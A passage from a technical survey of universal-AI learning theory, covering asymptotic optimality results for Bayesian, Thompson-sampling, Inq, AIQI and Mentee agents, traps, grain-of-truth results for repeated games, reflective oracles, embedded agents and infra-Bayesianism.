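
Hutter's self-optimizing theorem gives a condition under which the Bayes-optimal policy's value does approach the optimal value. Let a policy π generate the history in the true environment μ. Suppose there are policies π_1, π_2, … such that, for every candidate environment ν, the gap V_ν* − V_ν^(π_t) goes to zero on that history. Then the gap between V_μ* and the Bayes-optimal policy's value in μ also goes to zero on that history.

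The proof again uses linearity. The Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ, multiplied by μ's posterior weight, is at most the posterior average of that policy's gaps in all the candidates. This average is at most the corresponding average for π_t, because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value under ξ. The average for π_t goes to zero and the posterior weight of μ does not, so the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ must go to zero.

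The theorem's conclusion depends on which policy generates the history. If π explores thoroughly, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent given π's data would then act well. It does not imply that the agent would have collected such data itself, which requires the condition to hold on the Bayes-optimal policy's own histories.

It does hold in ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In these environments the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The policy π_t can ignore the past and explore from scratch, because exploring to any given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, and their share of the horizon shrinks to zero as the horizon grows. The result does not apply to AIXI, because it requires the agent's mixture to contain only environments of this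 kind. The guarantee also fails if the horizon is bounded, since a dogmatic prior can again keep the agent on a suboptimal policy.

### Thompson sampling

A Bayesian learner can do better by not always maximising expected reward. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws an environment ρ from the posterior and follows the best policy for ρ. In the general version, the agent follows that policy for an effective horizon H_t(ε_t), with ε_t shrinking to zero, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the resulting policy, π_T, is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, whatever the discount weights.

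For each candidate ν, the forecasts of ν and the mixture ξ under π_T merge if ν is true. So late in the agent's life, nearly all posterior weight is very probably on candidates whose forecasts under π_T are close to those of the true environment μ.

Agreement about π_T then forces agreement about other policies. With high probability, a finite set of candidates holds nearly all the posterior weight, and their weights never fall below some w_min > 0. The agent may draw any such candidate ν now and again at the next draw, so for the coming horizon it follows ν's best policy π_ν* with probability at least w_min². If μ and another surviving candidate ρ disagreed about the results of π_ν*, they would also disagree about π_T:

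D(μ^(π_ν*), ρ^(π_ν*)) ≤ D(μ^(π_T), ρ^(π_T)) / w_min².

The right-hand side is small, so μ and ρ give nearly the same value to the best policy of each. Hence

V_μ* ≈ V_ρ^(π_μ*) ≤ V_ρ* ≈ V_μ^(π_ρ*),

and the policy that the agent follows after drawing ρ is nearly optimal in μ.

This algorithm is guaranteed to be optimal only in mean, not almost surely. Suppose staying at home gives a reward of 1/2 per step and a two-step detour gives nothing, but for every k some candidate environment has the detour lead to a reward of 1 after step k. In the true environment, it never does. No finite history rules out all these candidates, so the agent starts the detour infinitely often. After the first step it should turn back, but it follows the policy it drew and takes the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of its policy at that point is at least (0.9 − 0.81)/2 = 0.045 below the optimal value.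 Since this happens infinitely often, the gap does not go to zero almost surely.

Thompson sampling can also explore far too much. Suppose there are n possible bandits with n + 1 arms each. In every bandit, the first arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, one other arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. If ε is small enough, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm, while a Thompson agent tries about n/2 arms before it finds the best one. Regret is the expected total reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy over the same period. Over n steps, the Bayes-optimal agent's regret is εn and the Thompson agent's is about n/2. If n = 100 and ε = 0.01, these are 1 and about 50.

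In other problems, a Thompson agent explores too little. *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) describes bandit problems where the most efficient way to learn is to take an action already known to be inferior. A Thompson agent rarely takes such an action, because it is seldom part of the best policy for the environment the agent draws.

### Agents with almost-sure guarantees

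*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented the first agent to achieve strong optimality in all computable environments, provided its effective horizon is bounded. The agent, Inq, usually takes the Bayes-optimal action but sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan of m steps chosen to change its posterior as much as possible in expectation. The probability of taking such a step is proportional to the expected information gain, up to a cap for each length m. Inq's prior has finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn and its probability of exploring goes to zero.

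Inq has some probability of taking every most-informative expedition, so accurate forecasts of its own behaviour again yield accurate forecasts of everything else. Simpler exploration schemes are not enough in such a large class. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that explores at random with probability 1/t may miss something that appears only once every 2^t steps.

All these agents maintain a model of the environment. In 2026, *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduced AIQI, which instead predicts its own future reward directly. For each action, a Bayesian mixture forecasts the discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded to one of M levels. AIQI takes the action with the highest forecast, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random. The true H-step reward becomes known only after H steps, so AIQI runs N interleaved predictors, each forecasting once every N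 steps.

AIQI is guaranteed, almost surely, to eventually stay within ε of the best value. The proof applies the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to the reward forecasts. Since AIQI acts at random with probability τ, it carries out any given plan of L steps with probability at least (τ/|𝒜|)^L, where |𝒜| is the number of actions. Its forecasts must therefore become accurate along every short plan, not just the path it usually takes. Choosing the best next action at each point along these plans then gives nearly optimal behaviour. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee's conditions allow τ = 0.001, M = 1,000, H = 66 and N = 104.

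The main assumption is that the mixture includes the true distribution of rewards under AIQI's own policy, which itself depends on the mixture. This is called a grain of truth. The discount weights must also shrink at least geometrically. AIQI learns what actions are worth to the policy that produced its data, so it can fail to learn optimal behaviour from another policy's data even where the self-optimizing theorem guarantees that AIXI would. The same proof technique shows that Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions as well as the environment, is also optimal to within ε when random exploration is added. This repairs an earlier result by removing the unjustified assumptions in its proof.

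### Traps

Some mistakes are permanent. Suppose that in one environment taking action α first gives reward 0 forever and taking β first gives reward 1 forever, and that in another environment the two are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes first, its regret after m steps is m in one of the two environments. It is still asymptotically optimal there, because after the wrong first action no policy can earn more than 0.

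Leike and colleagues therefore prove a regret bound only for recoverable environments. An environment is recoverable if an agent can behave as badly as possible until step t, switch to the best policy, and expect a value from then on that differs from what it would expect after following the best policy throughout by an amount that goes to zero as t grows. In such an environment, if the discount weights are positive and decreasing and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t, the average regret per step of any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean goes to zero.

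Recoverability is hard to satisfy under geometric discounting. If returning from a mistake takes ten unrewarded steps and the discount factor is 0.9, those steps account for 65 per cent of the remaining discount weight, however old the agent is. With weights e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t, so the share lost to ten steps tends to zero as the agent ages.

Asymptotic optimality is hazardous where mistakes are irreversible. In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward for ever. They prove that if a recognisable situation recurs infinitely often, a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of fixed length from it infinitely often. Suppose the agent stopped trying one of these plans after n − 1 attempts. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the n-th attempt, but pays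 1 for ever after it. The agent would behave the same way there and miss the reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment.

If one of those plans has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, trying it infinitely often will destroy the agent with probability 1. The agent avoids this only if such opportunities stop arising, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues say that Thompson sampling also tries everything, but they describe it as weakly optimal, which Leike and colleagues left open. AIQI faces the same risk because it never stops taking random actions and every short plan keeps a fixed minimum probability of being tried.

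As Cohen and colleagues note, this makes a Bayes-optimal agent's decision to stop exploring look more reasonable. Their proposed agent, Mentee, gives up asymptotic optimality and explores only by deferring to a mentor, who then chooses the action. The probability that it defers depends on how much it expects to learn. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its priors include the true environment and the mentor's policy, its value in the limit is at least the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. The mentor must be trusted to avoid the traps but need not be an expert.

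## Other agents and agents that are part of their world

The guarantees so far require the learner's prior to cover the true environment. A mixture over coins or computable environments easily meets this requirement when the environment does not depend on the learner's reasoning. The requirement is much harder to meet when the environment contains other agents trying to predict the learner, or contains the learner itself.

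### Players who learn to predict each other

In an infinitely repeated game, the players choose actions simultaneously in every round, and a fixed table gives each player's reward for each combination of actions. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its value by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way.

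In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used merging to show how players can reach such an equilibrium by learning. Each player knows its own rewards, sees everyone's actions, has independent beliefs about each opponent's policy and plays a best response to those beliefs. A player's beliefs about the others, combined with its own policy, give a distribution Q over the whole course of play, while the actual policies give the true distribution P. If P ≪ Q for every player, then all the players' forecasts merge with the truth. They proved that, almost surely, play then eventually stays within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce. The condition P ≪ Q holds if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive prior probability to the policies the others actually use.

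The players' own policies need not form that equilibrium, because merging does not correct a player's beliefs about how the others would react to a move it never makes. But everyone can see who has made an unexpected move, so one can construct the equilibrium from policies that produce nearly the same play and respond to each player's deviations as that player expects.

Leike gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3/4, and if both defect, each gets 1/4. A lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Policy g_t cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. Each player has a prior over g_0, g_1, g_2, … and g_∞, which never defects first. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best response to g_10 is g_9, because a player does best by defecting just before the opponent does. The best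 response to any prior over these policies is also one of them, so both players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate for ever or eventually both defect for ever.

### The grain of truth problem

This small class is unusual in containing its own best responses. Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, removes this property. Suppose a player has defected, the opponent has answered with a defection, and the player thinks tit-for-tat and g_∞ equally likely. Defecting forever is worth 0.25. Cooperating for two steps, then continuing to cooperate only if the opponent has returned to cooperation, is worth 0.9 · 0.75 = 0.675 against tit-for-tat and 0.81 · 0.25 = 0.2025 against g_∞, or about 0.44 on average. Every policy in the enlarged class defects at this point, so the best response lies outside the class.

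The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that class. Computability makes this hard. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and player 1 wins if the sides match, while player 2 wins if they differ. For any computable deterministic player, some computable opponent simulates it and wins every round. A player that learns to predict every computable opponent would start winning against this one too, so it cannot be both computable and deterministic. AIXI has an extreme form of this problem because its candidate environments are all computable, but no program can compute AIXI or even approximate it in the limit. A world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's candidates.

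John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for a broad range of repeated games, no class of policies can have all of the following properties:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The class is closed under simple modifications, such as swapping the names of actions.
- For every random policy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some fixed probability ε. Leike calls this purity.
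- Each player always has a nearly best response available in the class.

Matching pennies shows how these conditions conflict. Let π be player 1's policy and π′ be the deterministic policy that purity supplies. By the closure condition, player 2 can use a policy that always shows the opposite of what π′ would show. Player 1 then loses each round with probability greater than ε. If player 1 had learned to predict this deterministic opponent, it could win every round, so π is not a nearly best response.

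### Reflective oracles

Chapter 7 of Leike's thesis, which builds on work with Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, solves the problem with a reflective oracle. This device answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may use random bits and consult the same oracle. If the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle must answer yes, and if the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p, it must answer no. If the probability of a 1 is exactly p, it may answer at random.

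This freedom prevents self-contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is above 1/2, this probability is below 1/2, so the oracle should always answer no, which contradicts the choice of q. If q is below 1/2, the oracle should always answer yes, which is again a contradiction. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, and the program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2.

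As with Solomonoff's prior, programs that never produce an output leave some probability unassigned. The oracle in effect divides this probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so every program defines a proper distribution.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to construct one. Leike showed that one of them is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers, though the program can't determine how close its current guess is. The program searches through finite tables, where a table at level k answers the first k questions to a precision of 2^(−k). It extends a table only if the result is consistent, and backtracks when no extension is. Each level has finitely many tables, and the existence of an oracle guarantees an infinite path, so the program eventually settles on a table at every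 level.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, α and β, even when it can only approximate their values. A program outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, and the agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If V(α) is 0.7 and V(β) is 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, which approximation alone could never establish, the oracle's answer may be random, and so may the agent's choice.

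The resulting class consists of all policies that a program with access to the oracle can compute. It includes every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over the environments that such programs can compute. Deterministic versions of these optimal policies exist, but they are usually outside the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young described another obstacle in 2001. If small random amounts from a continuous distribution perturb the rewards, two actions almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then almost never randomise, and in games like matching pennies they fail to learn to predict each other. Leike replies that the class is countable, so arbitrary real-valued perturbations fall outside it. By assigning the missing probability, the oracle also influences the exact values in the players' mixtures and can make two actions tie.

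### Known and unknown games

Leike claims in his thesis that Kalai and Lehrer's result follows for this class, but does not prove that their conditions hold. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct one policy ζ in the class that dominates all the others, and each player expects its opponents to play ζ. The best response to these beliefs is also in the class, so ζ dominates it, and every player has a grain of truth. In a computable repeated game with known rewards, play therefore comes close to ε-Nash equilibrium play. Leike also says that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the players only have to be Bayesian.

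In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose evenly at random. Players who maximise expected reward can thus end up randomising, though a Bayesian is never required to. The result depends on all the players consulting the same oracle, which makes their predictions of one another consistent. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that equilibrium arises naturally only to the extent that a shared oracle is natural.

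If the players do not know the game, dogmatic priors can make Bayes-optimal play fail, as they can for a single agent. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies repeats the sequence α, α, β and player 2 always plays α. Player 1 wins 2/3 of the rounds and player 2 wins 1/3. Each player can have a dogmatic prior under which any departure from its sequence probably leads to reward 0 forever. Both players then learn the value of their own sequence, but neither plays a best response. Player 1 could win every round by always playing α, and player 2 could do so by repeating β, β, α. A player who knew the rules would not expect to be punished for deviating, because matching pennies has no such penalty.

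Thompson samplers avoid this problem. For each player, the game and the other players together form an ordinary environment. If the game is computable and the other players' policies are in the oracle class, this environment is among the player's candidates. Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class, so for every ε > 0, the probability that the player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. A program with the oracle can also compute the Thompson policy, so all the players can use it at once. They can have different discount weights and draw new environments at different times.

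In matching pennies, each Thompson sampler could guarantee itself a value of 1/2 by choosing at random, and the two players' values add up to 1. Both values therefore approach 1/2, and both players must randomise about evenly most of the time, because otherwise one could exploit the other.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they may end up always defecting, since that is also an equilibrium. They also do not generally learn to respond well in situations that never arise. By contrast, players who know one another's policies and have a reflective oracle have a Nash equilibrium in which each player would act optimally after every history, including those that never occur.

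### Agents that predict themselves

In games, each player still treats its own policy as outside the environment, as AIXI does. But a real agent runs on hardware that its surroundings can affect. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study joint AIXI, which uses one universal mixture to predict both its actions and its percepts. The agent's own actions then count as evidence, unlike in AIXI, and a hypothesis in the mixture gains weight by predicting them.

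In one environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never fully learns this rule. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the correct reward is below some fixed number less than 1, so the probability it gives to the whole run of correct rewards tends to zero. AIXI's ordinary mixture keeps that probability above a positive constant. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit copies the one before.

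No program can generate such a sequence of actions, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. If the mixture is rescaled in the same way as Solomonoff's prior, its forecasts converge on the correct percepts in every computable deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem.

Wyeth and Hutter mention the Blackwell–Dubins theorem only in a remark that dominance is stronger than the absolute continuity that merging results usually require, and none of their proofs uses it. Joint AIXI's actions come from a process that is harder to compute than any of its candidates, so nothing guarantees absolute continuity for the joint history. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them. They consider a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent way around the problem,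 because its candidates can then include its own behaviour. But that agent has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the model implies about an agent that improves itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025, develops this approach. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which describes the agent's own behaviour and everything around it. If the true universe has positive prior probability, then by the merging theorem the agent's forecasts of both its percepts and its own actions converge to the true probabilities. Reflective oracles again provide a class of universes large enough to include ones that contain such agents.

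An agent's choice can change when it predicts its own actions. Suppose that in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the rewards above, the agent believes with probability 0.9 that the other player will make the same choice as it does. Cooperating then has an expected reward of 0.9 · 0.75 = 0.675, and defecting has an expected reward of 0.9 · 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325. Cooperation is better whenever the probability of matching exceeds 2/3. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always expects to gain 1/4 by defecting.

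This way of choosing follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the rest of the world. In the paper, the belief that similar agents behave similarly comes from the simplicity prior. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the prior gives it more weight.

Agents of this kind converge to an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is within ε of the best according to its own beliefs about the universe. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent does not take. For example, an agent that always cooperates never tests its belief that if it defected, the other agent would defect too. The paper also defines an embedded equilibrium, which uses the true similarities between agents, but it guarantees convergence only to the subjective kind.

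### When no candidate is true

Reflective oracles allow the true environment to be one of the agents' hypotheses by making the agents extremely powerful. Vanessa Kosoy starts from the opposite assumption, that the world is too complex for the learner to describe completely. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that an agent reflecting on itself cannot have a perfect model of itself, and that ignoring the AI's place in its environment can hide ways it could fail.

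*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) presents a counterpart to the merging theorem for this situation. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, which may specify some features of the data and leave the rest open. One such hypothesis is that every second bit copies the one before. It allows any distribution for the bits being copied, including one chosen by an adversary who sees the forecasts. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of hypotheses, there is a forecaster whose forecasts almost surely converge to every hypothesis on the list that the true distribution satisfies.

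In the example, the forecaster's probability that a pair of bits will match tends to 1, both for the next pair and for the pair any fixed number of steps ahead. This holds however complex the copied bits are, so the forecaster succeeds even on the sequences where the unscaled universal mixture fails.

The forecasts work like prices in a betting market. Each hypothesis has gamblers whose bets would make money if the hypothesis were true and the forecasts violated it. Kosoy shows that prices can always be set so that the gamblers together make no net profit. Each gambler's winnings then stay bounded, so the forecasts cannot keep violating a true hypothesis.

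The convergence is weaker than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The forecasts approach a set of distributions in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares expectations of quantities that vary smoothly with the data. In the copying example, a difference that first appears k steps ahead counts for only 2^(−k). The result therefore makes forecasts reliable over a chosen period but, unlike convergence in total variation, does not cover events that depend on long-run frequencies.

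Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and the pseudonymous Diffractor present in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, extends the idea from forecasting to action. A hypothesis becomes a set of environments, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst environment in the set. If the set contains the true environment, the agent will get at least that expected utility without having to identify the environment.

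Learning from data takes some care, because a worst-case reasoner can regret its own plans. In an example from the introduction, the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says, but if the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Always saying "tails" gets an average of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side shown gets 1 and 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to always say "tails", because the worst case is then 0.5 rather than 0.25.

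If the coin shows heads and the agent conditions each environment on this before taking the worst case again, both answers score 0, so it has no reason to keep to its plan. The agent can avoid this by remembering how much expected utility each environment would have given had the coin shown tails, which is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Adding these amounts restores the original worst cases, 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads". Each element of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis therefore pairs a measure that need not sum to 1 with an amount of utility from the histories that did not occur.

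In the example, if the first environment is the true one, the agent earns 0.5 on average when it could have earned 1. The guarantee is only a lower bound, so the agent's value may not approach the best attainable in the true environment. A very broad hypothesis is more likely to contain the truth but may guarantee very little. The agent also still needs some assumption of realizability, since at least one hypothesis must hold. An agent with a prior over several hypotheses can learn which to rely on, but only if the class is learnable, and traps can prevent that here too.

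The worst-case rule also handles environments that respond to the agent's policy and not just its actions. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent not to take a second box, which holds a thousand. The hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction, and a wrong prediction is defined to give the agent infinite reward. The worst case is therefore always an environment where the prediction is correct. Taking only the closed box guarantees a million dollars, while taking both guarantees a thousand, so the agent takes only the closed box.

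Kosoy and Diffractor argue that a general AI's environment is the whole world, including the AI itself, so theory that assumes the true environment is among the agent's candidates is usually only a toy model. Reinforcement learning, the setting that matters for alignment, had few guarantees without that assumption, and later work has looked for them. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which the founders now recommend as an introduction, covers decision processes whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within a set. An agent can use these to ignore detail in a complicated environment and still have a performance guarantee. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) continues the work on regret bounds.
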